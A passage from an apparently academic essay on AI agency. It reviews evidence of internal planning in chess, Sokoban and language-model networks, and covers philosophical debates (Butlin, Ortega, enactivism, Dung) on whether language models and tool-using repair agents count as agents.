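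One system can do both selection and control. A chess program is a controller because it can't take back a move, but it chooses each move by selection among imagined continuations. Demski likens the difference to the one between a map and the territory. The search finds the best option according to the program's model, but the program succeeds or fails in the real game. The floodgate machine has the same structure but makes only one move. A guided missile that steers by a formula may have no selection inside it.

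A network that makes good choices could therefore be comparing options internally or applying something more like the missile's formula. Demski thinks a controller with a search inside is clearly "agent-like", and that systems become agent-like somewhere before that point.

### Strong chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues tested how well a network could play chess without a search program in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16, an engine that searches through possible continuations, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, which produced 15.3 billion estimates. They used supervised learning to train transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict these estimates.

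Their largest network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Its rating against other programs was only 2299. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, compared with 99.8% for Stockfish. Memorization can't explain the puzzle score, because only 1.33% of the positions were in the training data.

However, choosing a move took about 30 passes in a typical position, because the network scored each legal move separately. A simple rule then picked the move with the highest score. This rule selected only among immediate moves, so any consideration of later moves had to happen within a pass. Ruoss and colleagues also trained small networks to output the best move in one pass. These solved 65.7% of a smaller set of puzzles, while networks of the same size that scored every move solved 83.3%. Most of the gap seems to come from the scoring networks having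 many more training examples.

With the number of weights held constant, networks with 2 layers solved 54.7% of the puzzles and those with 8 solved 79.5%, but doubling the depth to 16 layers raised this only to 81.3%. Depth would be expected to help if the layers carry out successive steps of look-ahead. But networks with 4 layers did worse than those with 2, and deeper networks can be better for other reasons. The results show that a network can approximate what a search finds, but not how it does so.

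### Future moves inside a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied this question in Leela Chess Zero, which normally combines a network with a search program, as AlphaGo does. They removed the search and examined the policy network, which has 15 layers and rates every legal move in a single forward pass. The network keeps a separate set of activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, for each of the 64 squares.

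They chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then checkmates on h4. A player who didn't consider the rook's move would think the knight move just loses a knight.

For each puzzle, the researchers changed the board slightly, for instance by removing a piece, so that the network preferred a different move. They ran the network on both boards and copied the activations for one square in one layer from the altered run into the original run. If the network was using the information stored at that square, this should make it less likely to choose the right move.

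The square where the player's *following* move would land, h4 in the example, was unusually important. Changing it at layer 10 reduced the log odds of the right first move by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Changing the most influential other square in each puzzle, apart from the altered square and the square where the first move lands, reduced the log odds by an average of only 0.55, which would lower 50% to 37%.

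They also found a component that passes information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. Blocking that path by setting a single number in the component to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Setting the component's other 4,095 numbers to zero together had a much smaller effect. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's activations, to predict the square where the player's following move would land. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

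The probe shows that the network contains information about the later move, and the interventions show that its current choice depends on that information. This is much better evidence of look-ahead than strong play is. But Jenner and colleagues chose difficult puzzles where look-ahead was likely, and they followed only one line of play in each. They did not test whether the network compares different lines, which selection requires.

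*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested this on 609 puzzles with two good first moves that the network rated about equally. Disrupting the square of the later move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line's first move. This suggests that the network compares the two lines by where they lead.

Cruz also found information about moves as far ahead as the seventh, counting both players' moves. The seventh is the player's own fourth move. A probe could barely read it, and Cruz thinks it is near the network's limit.

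### When the network finds the answer and plays something else

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the same network would play if it stopped after each layer. Its tournament rating was 351 with no layers, 1,055 after ten, 1,356 after thirteen and 2,268 after all fifteen. In one puzzle, it would have played simple captures in the early layers, a check by the middle ones, and the winning knight sacrifice only at the end.

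In other puzzles, the network ranked the winning move first in a middle layer but chose a different move in its final output. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", 45.6% of which end in checkmate. They repeated the earlier experiments on them and found that look-ahead worked much as it does in puzzles the network solves. The later layers then replaced the winning move, usually with a quieter, safer one.

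To test this explanation, they adjusted the activations to make the network respond less to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same change solved 519 more and failed 129 that it had previously solved.

Finding look-ahead in a network therefore doesn't establish that the look-ahead produced a particular output. The same is true of human chess players, who sometimes see a winning sacrifice and play a safer move anyway. But anyone who counts an output as an action only if the system produced it for the sake of its results would have to check each output separately.

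### Plans in a box-pushing game

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned the game by reinforcement learning, without a built-in model of what its moves would do. They required a planner to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be guided by them when it acts.

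They trained probes to read, for each square, whether the network would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. Together, the probes' outputs usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Some of these routes changed as the network ran. In one level, the network began with an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one.

They then changed the network's plans. They built levels with a short route, which the network would normally take, and a long one. They added the pattern for "never" to the network's activations on squares along the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route, and how often it did so when they added random patterns of similar size instead.

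| Layer changed | Long route for the player | Same, random patterns | Long route for a box | Same, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This network is not a single-pass system, because it carries an internal state from one move to the next, runs three rounds of computation per move, and sees the board again after each move. To separate the effect of its internal computation from that of its interaction with the world, Bush and colleagues made it stand still for the first five moves of a level, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation. Its plans became better predictions of its later actions, although the board had not changed and so gave it no new information. They also report evidence of planning in a different type of Sokoban network, a ResNet, which passes its input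 through a stack of layers.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of how a similar Sokoban network plans. The network's connections encode how each move changes a position and extend a plan forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. An obstacle produces negative values that spread back along the path and erase its last few steps, so another path can form.

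The discussion of Bratman's theory left open whether a network could reconsider a plan because of its own calculations, like the route planner whose chosen bridge leads nowhere useful. The Sokoban network appears to do this over several rounds of computation, but without new information from outside.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

Claude 3.5 Haiku writes one token (a word or part of a word) per forward pass. Lindsey and colleagues gave it the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to find the rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

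When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the words leading up to it to fit. They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the line ended with the inserted word in 70% of cases. When they tested the intervention at different positions, it had an effect only at the line break. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their tools missed some of its plans.

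The model chooses the intended ending in one pass and uses it in later ones, so the whole line doesn't show planning and acting within a single pass. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives a simpler example. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should choose "an" to suit the word that will follow, "accountant".

Hanna and Ameisen say that a model plans only if it has an internal representation of a later word that causes it both to write that word and to write suitable text before it. They tested whether Qwen-3 models chose "a" or "an" to match the word that followed. The smallest model always wrote "a", while the one with 14 billion parameters wrote "an" in over 80% of the cases that needed it. Removing the internal features for words such as "accountant" made "an" less likely, and strengthening them fivefold where a model had failed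 to write "an" made it more likely.

The same models did much less planning in couplets. Hanna and Ameisen got the larger models to use a new rhyme about 40% of the time by changing the features for a rhyme at the end of the first line. But the words before the new rhyme didn't make it any easier to reach, so the models had represented the rhyme sound without using it to shape the rest of the line. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning several tokens ahead is rare in these models but becomes more common with size.

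*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) found a similar gap between what a model represents and what it uses. Probes could detect the coming rhyme at the line break in all three model families studied, but only one model, Gemma-3-27B, used that information to produce the rhyme.

Studies that only read information out of a model therefore need careful interpretation. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) reports that predictions of a model's later outputs from its activations become much less accurate the further ahead those outputs are. Hanna and Ameisen would not infer planning even from successful predictions, since one could predict many future outputs of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6.

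How far ahead language models can plan also varies. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, found that it depends on the task, and that models keep some information about correct continuations that they don't use. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) points out that researchers in several earlier studies fixed the distance when they designed their probes. The models in these experiments are also much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Planning increased with model size in Qwen-3, so the short distance those models planned ahead is poor evidence about what larger models can do.

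### Planning or stored patterns

A sceptic can accept all these results and still deny that the networks plan. Chess players recognise thousands of tactical patterns, and a network with a hundred million weights can store many more. It might have learned that a sacrifice works in a certain arrangement of knight, pawn and rook, and it might represent the rook's later square only as part of that pattern.

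Cruz found that the chess network handles different kinds of puzzle differently, and that one of its most important components matters more when checkmate is near. He says he cannot determine whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns. The Qwen-3 models can plan ahead to write "an" before "accountant", but they mostly cannot plan a rhyme, which suggests separate planning skills rather than one general method.

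Other evidence is harder to explain as memorization of whole positions and their answers. The component that passes information from the third move back to the first can also pass it back from the fifth, so the network seems to reuse one mechanism at different distances. The Sokoban network could form plans in levels unlike those it trained on, with extra boxes or with walls that appeared during play. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) tests a chess network without search on positions unlike those in its training, and concludes that it can combine what it has learned in new ways.

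The two explanations also overlap, since any planner needs some stored patterns. The Sokoban network needs one linking a push to the left with the box moving one square left, and a person planning a route relies on similar knowledge. A network is reacting if its patterns connect a position directly to a move, but it is planning in the ordinary sense if they connect moves to their results and it combines several of them to choose between moves. By this standard, the Sokoban network plans. The chess network looks ahead and probably compares some lines of play, but nobody has described its method in enough detail to say how much of its play comes from this.

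This undermines one reason for requiring a sensing-acting loop, that only a system in a loop could choose an output for the sake of what comes later. A defender of loop definitions can accept this and still say that selecting an output is not the same as acting. On this view, a network that ran once and found a brilliant sacrifice would have solved a chess problem, but only the larger system that plays the game would be an agent.

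### Copying a search engine

The way the chess networks were trained might count against them. Ruoss and colleagues trained theirs to predict Stockfish's estimates. Jenner and colleagues report that the version of Leela they studied was trained by supervised learning on searches guided by an earlier model. In both cases, a search program had already worked out which moves led to good results, so one could say that the networks only reproduce choices that something else made to win.

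Butlin's argument about supervised copies supports this view, and he would probably deny that the network trained on Stockfish is an agent. Leela is a less clear case. Its developers repeatedly use a network to guide a search as it plays games against itself, then train a network to match the search. The whole process is sensitive to how moves affect later positions and results, but in the last round of training, considered alone, the network was learning to match labels.

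Someone who judges a system by how it produces its output would reach a different conclusion. Suppose a student learns chess only from an answer book that gives the best move in each position. There are too many positions to memorise, so the student learns to work out where moves lead. If the student later sacrifices a knight because it leads to checkmate, it would be strange to say that the book's author chose the move. The experiments on Leela suggest that something similar happened with the network. It acquired look-ahead because of the labels it was trained on, but in many puzzles it chooses its move partly because of that look-ahead.

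The training labels may still determine what goal the network pursues. Stockfish's labels gave every forced checkmate a 100% chance of winning, whether it took three moves or five, so training on them did not favor the faster one. The network also had no memory of its earlier moves, so it could alternate between two winning plans, and it sometimes failed to win at all. Ruoss and colleagues had to add a rule that let Stockfish choose the move in such positions.

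This behaviour looks more like reproducing labels than trying to win. But it also fits an agent that values having a winning position and doesn't care how soon the game ends. On Bratman's theory, the network lacks an intention to carry out either plan, since nothing commits it to the one it started. It could still be a purposive agent, which pursues goals without making lasting plans.

Kenton and colleagues would not count the frozen network as an agent by itself, however far ahead it looks. If someone changed the rules so that knights moved like bishops, the network could not detect the change, because its input describes only the position. Experiments with altered boards show that it does respond when a change to the board alters what a sacrifice would lead to. Whether that counts as adapting its policy is as unclear as it was for the thermostat with a switch.

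The intentional stance is more favourable to calling the network an agent, as it was for AlphaGo's network. It fails in the forgotten puzzles, where someone who assumed that the network was trying to win would often expect checkmate and see a quiet move instead. A better description might be that the network tries to win but is too cautious about sacrifices, which still describes an agent.

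## Language models, from one forward pass to tool use in a loop

A chess network that rates the legal moves once may be only one part of the system that plays the game. With language models there are more systems to distinguish. The same model can rate the possible next words, write an essay, talk with a person or spend hours repairing a program, and people use the model's name for the whole system in each case. Whether a language model is an agent is therefore four separate questions, one for each system.

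### Four systems with one name

The smallest system is one forward pass, which takes in the text so far and returns a probability for each possible next token. A small separate program called a sampler then chooses a token, usually with some randomness.

If the system also includes the sampler and the software that adds each new token to the text, it can write a whole answer. Its outputs are added unchanged to its later inputs and affect them in no other way. The only new information a returned token gives the model is which of the likely tokens the sampler drew. In this respect, the system is like the calculator that finds square roots by Newton's method.

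One could count the growing text as the model's environment, just as the radioactive crumbs were part of the environment of Steels's vehicles. The model would then have a sensing-acting loop, and it does use what it has written, for example when it works through a sum step by step. But the crumbs led the vehicles to real rocks, while the text the model adds gives it no new information from outside. If it writes "the tests pass", its next input will include those words whether or not anyone has run the tests.

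In a conversation, a person can tell the model what happened after its last reply. For example, the model suggests a fix, and the person tries it and reports that it failed. Milička (2024), in *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*, argues that a language model alone lacks agency because it has no interface with the world. A thermostat's interface is a sensor and a switch. In most uses of a language model, a person provides the interface. Whether a loop through a person counts as sensing and acting is as disputed here as it was for MYCIN.

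A language-model agent replaces the person with software, which Guo and colleagues call the harness. The harness selects the model's input and stores files. It also runs the commands that the model writes, which have no effect on their own, and adds the results to the next input.

| System | What it senses | What it does | Does its output change its later input? | Was its training sensitive to that change? |
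|---|---|---|---|---|
| One forward pass | The text so far | Rates possible next tokens | No | No, if it learned only to predict text |
| Text generated token by token | The prompt and its own earlier tokens | Writes an answer | Yes, by adding the same tokens | Only if training scored whole answers |
| Conversation | A person's messages as well | Replies | Yes, through the person | Often only within each reply |
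| Language-model agent | Results of commands as well | Runs programs, edits files, searches | Yes, through the computer | Increasingly, yes |

The last column can vary while the others stay the same, because engineers can put a model that has only ever predicted text into a harness.

Milička also separates the model from the characters it can simulate, such as a patient teacher or a villain, and attributes agentic behaviour to the characters, not the model. This helps explain how a model with no goals of its own could produce goal-directed text. The objection that a simulated character only seems to act, as a character in a novel does, is stronger for a story than for a harness, where a character's command to delete a file actually deletes it.

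### One repair, done two ways

Suppose a shop's software crashes whenever it prints a report for a month with no sales, because a function divides the month's total by the number of sales, which is zero.

A model that gives a single answer receives the complaint and the file containing the function. It writes a change that makes the function return 0 when there are no sales. The report no longer crashes, but another part of the software uses the same function to draw a chart, which now shows an average sale of zero for the empty month when it should show a gap. The model stops after writing the change, so it receives no information about the error in the chart.

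A language-model agent might start with the same mistake:

| Step | Command | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the file | The line that divides by the number of sales |
| 2 | Edit the function to return 0 if there are no sales | The edited file |
| 3 | Run the tests | The report test passes, but the chart test fails because the empty month appears as 0 |
| 4 | Search for other uses of the function | The report and the chart both use it |
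| 5 | Edit the function to return "no value", and make the report print a dash | The edited files |
| 6 | Run the tests | All pass |
| 7 | Submit | Nothing, because the task is over |

The test in step 3 fails the way it does only because of the edit in step 2, so the effect claim is true of the system. The use claim is also true of it, because the failed test leads to the second edit.

Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, describe such a repair mathematically. The model cannot see the full state of the computer. It chooses each command from the history

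hₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

where o₀ is the description of the problem, each a is a command, and each later o is what the computer printed in response. Unlike the table for the two-square vacuum cleaner, this history includes the system's own actions. Each command is itself a short text, which the model writes one token at a time, so a single line of the repair can contain dozens of forward passes.

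A single answer can also succeed. A model that received every relevant file might predict the trouble with the chart, much as the floodgate machine predicts the flood. Golubev and colleagues mention SWE-RL, which trains a model to write the complete change in one go, with strong results. Engineers can therefore set up the same task as a single decision or a long interaction.

### Butlin on text prediction

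In 2022, Butlin considered models such as GPT-3 that had learned only to predict the next word. In training, such a model guesses a word, receives the right one and adjusts its weights. Its guess has no effect on what it reads next. When people later use the model to write, each word it produces affects its next input, so it would be useful for the model to choose words for their later effects. Butlin argues that the model had no opportunity to learn to do this, because nothing in its training depended on such effects.

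Butlin also considers beam search, a method used in translation, in which the program develops several possible sentences at once and outputs the most probable. He denies that looking ahead in this way is enough for agency, because the output is the whole sentence and the program does not choose it for its effect on later inputs. He says the same of a model that learned to look ahead internally, if it did so only to make its next word more likely to be right.

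This last case is no longer hypothetical, given the evidence that Qwen-3 models write "an" because "accountant" will follow. Butlin can accept that evidence and still say that the model writes "an" because it is the likely word, not in order to bring "accountant" about. But the distinction is a fine one, because during use, writing "an" makes it easier to continue with "accountant", and the model's internal representation of "accountant" causes it to write "an". On an account of agency based on present causes, that would be a small piece of instrumental behaviour, so Butlin has to rely on the model's history to exclude it.

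Butlin did not rule out agency for language models in general. A chatbot might predict how a person would respond to each possible reply, evaluate the resulting conversations and choose its reply accordingly. He thought this would be instrumental action, and that a model's skill at prediction was a crucial step towards it.

His later verdicts are more generous in *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, lecture slides on a paper he published in 2024. There he counts a system as sensitive to instrumental value if it responds to information about goals by changing itself in ways that make it more likely to reach them over several steps. The change need not be in the weights, because a model can also learn from the text in its context. A chatbot without further training is therefore a borderline case, depending on how systematic this learning is.

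Butlin counts chatbots that engineers have trained further with human ratings as agents, with reservations. The training gives early tokens credit for the quality of the whole reply, but it usually scores single replies rather than whole conversations. His clearest case of an agent is Reflexion, in which a language model evaluates its own attempts at a task and uses the evaluations when it tries again.

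This change matters for the history claim. If learning within a single task is enough for agency, the loop a system is running in now can make it an agent. A model with an unsuitable training history can then become part of an agent when someone puts it in the right harness.

### Taking one's own words as evidence

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, found a different problem with using a predictor to act. Their simplest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert has been told which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model learns from recordings of the expert, but the recordings don't include this information.

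In the recordings, the expert always opens the box that contains the prize, so the model correctly learns to predict a prize after every choice. When the model has to choose, it has no information about where the prize is and picks a box at random. It then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, although the true probability is still 1/2, because it treats its own choice as if it came from someone who knew where the prize was.

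The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention, written do(a), which carries no information about what came before it. If θ is the box with the prize and a is the box the model chose, then

P(θ = a | a) = 1, but P(θ = a | do(a)) = 1/2

The error can persist even when the model gets feedback. Ortega and colleagues also simulated five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which machine is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose a model that has learned from this expert gives each machine a 20% chance of being the best, then plays machine 3 and loses. The table shows how it would update its belief about machine 3 in each case.

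| How the model treats its own play | Weight for machine 3 | Weight for each other machine | Chance that machine 3 is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the expert's choice | 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 | 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075 | 33% |
| As an intervention | 0.25 | 0.75 | 8% |

A loss on machine 3 should make the model doubt that machine, but the model becomes more confident in it, because it gives more weight to having chosen the machine than to the result. In one simulated run of twenty plays, a model that made this error played machine 3 nineteen times and won five times in all. In two other runs with the same error, one model settled on machine 2 and the other found the best machine. In all three runs that treated plays as interventions, the model was mostly playing the best machine by the end.

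Ortega and colleagues imagine the same thing happening to a chatbot that takes fast-food orders. The chatbot guesses that the menu has cheeseburgers, and when the customer corrects it, saying the menu has tacos, it agrees. When asked again, it returns to cheeseburgers, because its earlier guess is still in the text and looks like it was written by someone who had read the menu. In the software repair, a model might similarly write that the fault is in the chart and then treat this as a finding.

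This result weakens the case for counting the growing text as an environment that the model senses. A system can learn about the world from the effects of its actions, but not from the mere fact that it acted. In token-by-token generation, the model gets back only its own actions, which are the tokens it has produced. A failed test is an effect of an action and can show that the model's earlier statement was wrong.

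The confused predictor may still be an agent. A person who mistakes a lucky guess for knowledge still acts on it, and Ortega and colleagues themselves call pre-trained language models agents. They also say that the problem is negligible if the observations reveal enough about what the expert knew. Detailed error messages may reveal enough in many repairs.

Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model act during training, and then having the expert show what they would have done at that point. This resembles DAgger, but DAgger helps a policy that makes mistakes in unfamiliar situations, while the problem here remains even for a model that predicts the expert perfectly. Recordings alone can't solve it, because once the model chooses differently from the expert, the recording no longer shows what would happen next.

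MATS, a research training programme, describes later work that adds a related problem called predictor-policy incoherence. As a model produces a series of actions, it implicitly predicts what sort of policy is producing them, and that prediction affects its next action. For instance, a model that blunders early in a chess game might go on to play like a weak player, even though it could play better.

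### A library that talks

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) applies the three conditions of the enactive account to ChatGPT. It concludes that ChatGPT fails the conditions on individuality and normativity, and partly fails the one on interactional asymmetry. The enactive objection to language models has little to do with how well they predict.

Barandiaran and Almendros argue that ChatGPT lacks individuality because people build and maintain it, and its own activity does nothing to sustain it. They also find it hard to say what the individual would be, since ChatGPT has nothing like a bacterium's membrane to mark its boundary. The input is a grid of numbers, the model is a set of operations on such grids, and the hardware works the same way whatever it is processing.

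Some argue that a language model lacks norms of its own because engineers chose the measure of error used in training and nothing is at stake for the model when it fails. As evidence, they point out that a model can often find the mistakes in its earlier answer when asked, but will not notice them otherwise.

Barandiaran and Almendros are less definite about asymmetry. A prompt starts the model, and its weights and the sampler then determine the path it follows. But feeding the output back as input lets the model alter that path as it goes. Memory, planning, self-evaluation, tools and cooperation with other models extend this ability. Barandiaran and Almendros therefore concede that a well-designed harness brings a model closer to being the source of what it does. They compare the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to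 pursue his aims.

They call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks", which can draw on a vast amount of human writing and answer in conversation but has no purposes of its own. In their terms, a machine performs operations and a person performs actions, but both can carry out the same task, such as writing the fix for the shop's software.

The agent corrects its first edit without anyone asking it to, because the failed test appears in its input. This counts against one part of Barandiaran and Almendros's evidence. They could reply that the prompts now merely come from the harness instead of a person. That seems right, but people also discover many of their mistakes only when something goes wrong in front of them. The argument about what is at stake is stronger, because it applies however the system discovers its mistakes.

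Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, deny agency to the language models of the time without requiring life or consciousness. They hold that an agent is a system that things can be "up to". A cat can decide whether to scratch the couch but not whether to shed hair. What is up to an agent depends on three factors, and the agent's actions change these factors in turn:

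- its accessible history, or what it has learned and achieved as an individual;
- its adaptive repertoire, or the ways it can interact with its surroundings, which it can extend;
- its external environment.

An agent must also be able to develop new goals while it pursues its original ones. A capuchin monkey that learns to crack nuts with a stone may then try cracking other things.

One of the two systems Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil test is Coscientist, which used GPT-4 in 2023 to plan and run chemistry experiments. It could search the web, read documentation, run code and control laboratory equipment. It had a loop and acted on real chemicals, but Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil consider it more of a tool than an agent because it had only those four tools and kept nothing from one experiment to the next.

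The other system was a simulated town whose 25 inhabitants each ran on a language model. The software recorded what each character did and saw, retrieved the relevant memories before each action, and had the model summarise them from time to time. One character, told to organise a Valentine's Day party, invited nine others, and three of the nine invited more people. Some guests changed their plans for the day to attend. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil accept that these characters fit their model inside the simulation, but they doubt the design would work as well in the open world. They expected someone to combine the two designs soon, and thought qualifying systems might already exist by the time their paper appeared.

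The two denials rest on incompatible standards. Barandiaran and Almendros use the bacterium as their model of an agent, whereas van Lier and Muñoz-Gil exclude single-celled organisms because such an organism's responses depend on its kind rather than on what it has learned individually. Giving a language model a lasting memory and the ability to write new tools could therefore satisfy van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, but it would not answer the main enactive objection.

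### Training on long tasks with tools

Engineers now train language models in the kind of loop that the models of 2022 lacked. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports that the developers of Qwen3-Coder, a coding model, used reinforcement learning on long interactions with 20,000 parallel environments. Guo and colleagues also find that engineers increasingly train planning, tool use and error recovery into the model instead of leaving them to the harness.

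Golubev and colleagues describe one such process, which started with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model with downloadable weights, and 7,249 repair tasks from real Python projects. The model could run commands, search and edit files, and submit its work. Individual commands earned no reward. The model earned 1 if its final change passed a set of tests and 0 if it did not, with a deduction for taking too many steps.

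They first had the model attempt each task ten times, then trained it to imitate the 6,548 attempts that succeeded. This is supervised learning, but it blurs Butlin's distinction because the labels are the model's own commands, and their results determined which ones it learned from.

Reinforcement learning followed. The model made ten attempts at a task, and the training method compared each attempt's reward with the average:

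advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose three of the ten attempts succeed, with no deductions. The average is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.46, so each success has an advantage of about 1.53 and each failure about −0.65. The method makes every token in a successful attempt more likely and every token in a failed one less likely. If all ten attempts have the same result, the method discards them because it can't learn anything from them.

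A search command that earns no reward itself can therefore become more common because it tends to lead to a successful repair. The method also credits useless commands in successful attempts, but over many attempts they should gain less credit. The method works much like Monte Carlo control, which Butlin counts as sufficient for agency.

This answers his 2022 argument as it applies to models trained in this way, because their outputs affected their inputs during training and the training evaluated whole sequences. It doesn't answer the argument as it applies to a model trained only to predict text.

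Reinforcement learning on single answers is harder to classify. Golubev and colleagues point out that one can treat a whole answer to a mathematics problem as one action, which makes the task a bandit problem, like playing a slot machine. One can also treat each token as an action, which gives many steps but no feedback from the environment between them. Butlin denies that bandit learners are generally agents, but he accepts training that gives early tokens credit for later ones as grounds for agency. His verdict on the same training could therefore depend on whether one treats the whole answer or each token as an action.

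Training in a loop also gives a model some incentive to stop treating its own words as evidence, because it will fail more tests and receive less reward if it decides too early where a fault lies. This doesn't guarantee that it will stop, and Ortega and colleagues' analysis still applies wherever the tests don't expose the mistake.

### What the scores measure

Golubev and colleagues tested the model on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software repair problems. They report its average success rate on a single attempt and the share of problems it solved at least once in ten attempts.

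| Stage of training | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.4% | 31.0% |
| After imitating its own successes | 20.5% | 43.0% |
| After the first stage of reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 54.6% |
| After the second stage | 39.0% | 58.4% |

The model could read the results of its commands at every stage, so the rise from 11.4% to 39.0% is an effect of training, not of feedback during a repair. The original model often failed because it wrote commands in the wrong format, and part of the early gain came from correcting this.

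The two columns allow a limited comparison of the same model with and without feedback. If the fully trained model made ten attempts at each problem, picking one at random would give a working repair 39.0% of the time. Picking one after seeing the test results would raise that to 58.4%. The model and its attempts are the same in both cases, so the difference of 19.4 percentage points comes entirely from knowing the test results.

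That information arrives after the model has finished, so it is used to choose among complete answers, not to correct one along the way. Measuring what the loop itself adds would require running the same model on the same problems with the results of its commands hidden.

### Those who still deny agency

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, object to treating language-model agents as normal agents that keep coherent goals and adapt to new contexts. They argue that a harness does not remove the model's faults, such as making things up, behaving unpredictably and being vulnerable to prompts designed to defeat its safeguards. Barandiaran and Almendros similarly worry that errors accumulate when no person is there to catch them, as they can when a copied policy runs in a loop.

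These are good reasons not to rely on such a system, but weaker reasons to deny that it acts, since the boat that overcorrects and the person who keeps changing plans are also unreliable. A defender of Perrier and Bennett could say that a system must keep a goal for some minimum time to count as having one. The repair agent keeps its goal from the complaint to the final test, though mostly because the complaint stays in its input.

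Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* that current AI systems lack even basic agency, because they pursue objectives that people set in advance and because they cannot adapt to new contexts or learn from experience as it happens. A bacterium, by contrast, continually adjusts to its surroundings to survive.

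The claim about adaptation is hard to defend for the repair agent, which changes its approach after a failed test. Its weights stay fixed, so nothing it learns lasts beyond the task unless the harness saves it. But it does adapt within the task, and a bacterium swimming towards sugar doesn't have to learn anything permanent either.

The claim about objectives is still true, because a person supplied the complaint and engineers decided that passing tests would count as success. Chai and Railton agree that people set most of the goals of current AI agents and that these systems are free mainly to choose subgoals and plans, but still call them agents. A driverless taxi, for example, chooses the route to a destination set by its passenger.

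The lecture slides describe a test by Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini that could help to distinguish a system whose goals come from someone else from one whose actions do too. On this test, a marionette has no mental states of its own, because the puppeteer's beliefs and desires about each movement explain that movement. The engineers' beliefs and desires explain why the repair agent tries to pass tests, but no engineer had any beliefs about its second edit, so they don't explain why it made the chart leave a gap.

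An enactive critic can accept all of this and still object that nothing matters to the system itself, whoever controls each step. If the shop's report keeps crashing, the shop loses money, but the model's weights remain on the disk unchanged. Engineers could make the harness shut down after too many failed repairs, but that would only imitate a stake unless the repairs also helped maintain the system, as feeding does for a bacterium.

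## Degrees of agency and the classification of other borderline systems

The software-repair agent corrects its mistakes but has nothing at stake, while a bacterium has its life at stake but cannot plan. A yes-or-no label leaves out most of what is interesting about either one. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* favors describing how much of several properties each system has. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether a system is an agent depends on the observer's choices. On either view, it could be a mistake to look for one condition, such as a loop, that separates agents from everything else.

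### Dung's five dimensions

The most basic dimension is *goal-directedness*. A system is minimally goal-directed if it aims for certain states in many different situations and maintains them when something disturbs them. Dung follows Dennett in holding that a system has a goal if supposing so helps people predict, understand or control it. A pocket calculator is not goal-directed because it doesn't keep seeking out any state. A chess program is minimally goal-directed because people can sometimes predict its moves by supposing that it wants to capture the opponent's queen.

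To score high, a system must work out the value of each action by predicting its outcome and judging how good that outcome would be. Experimenters can test for this by making a reward worthless after training. An animal that works out the value of its actions should stop pursuing the reward at once, while one that has only stored a value for the action will carry on for a while, as would the Q-learner that learned to wait for a reward of 10.

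*Autonomy* begins with the ability to start one's own behaviour. ChatGPT acts only when prompted, whereas a program that plays a video game keeps acting without prompts. A system has more autonomy if it relies more on what it has learned than on what its designer built in, and if it can develop goals the designer never gave it.

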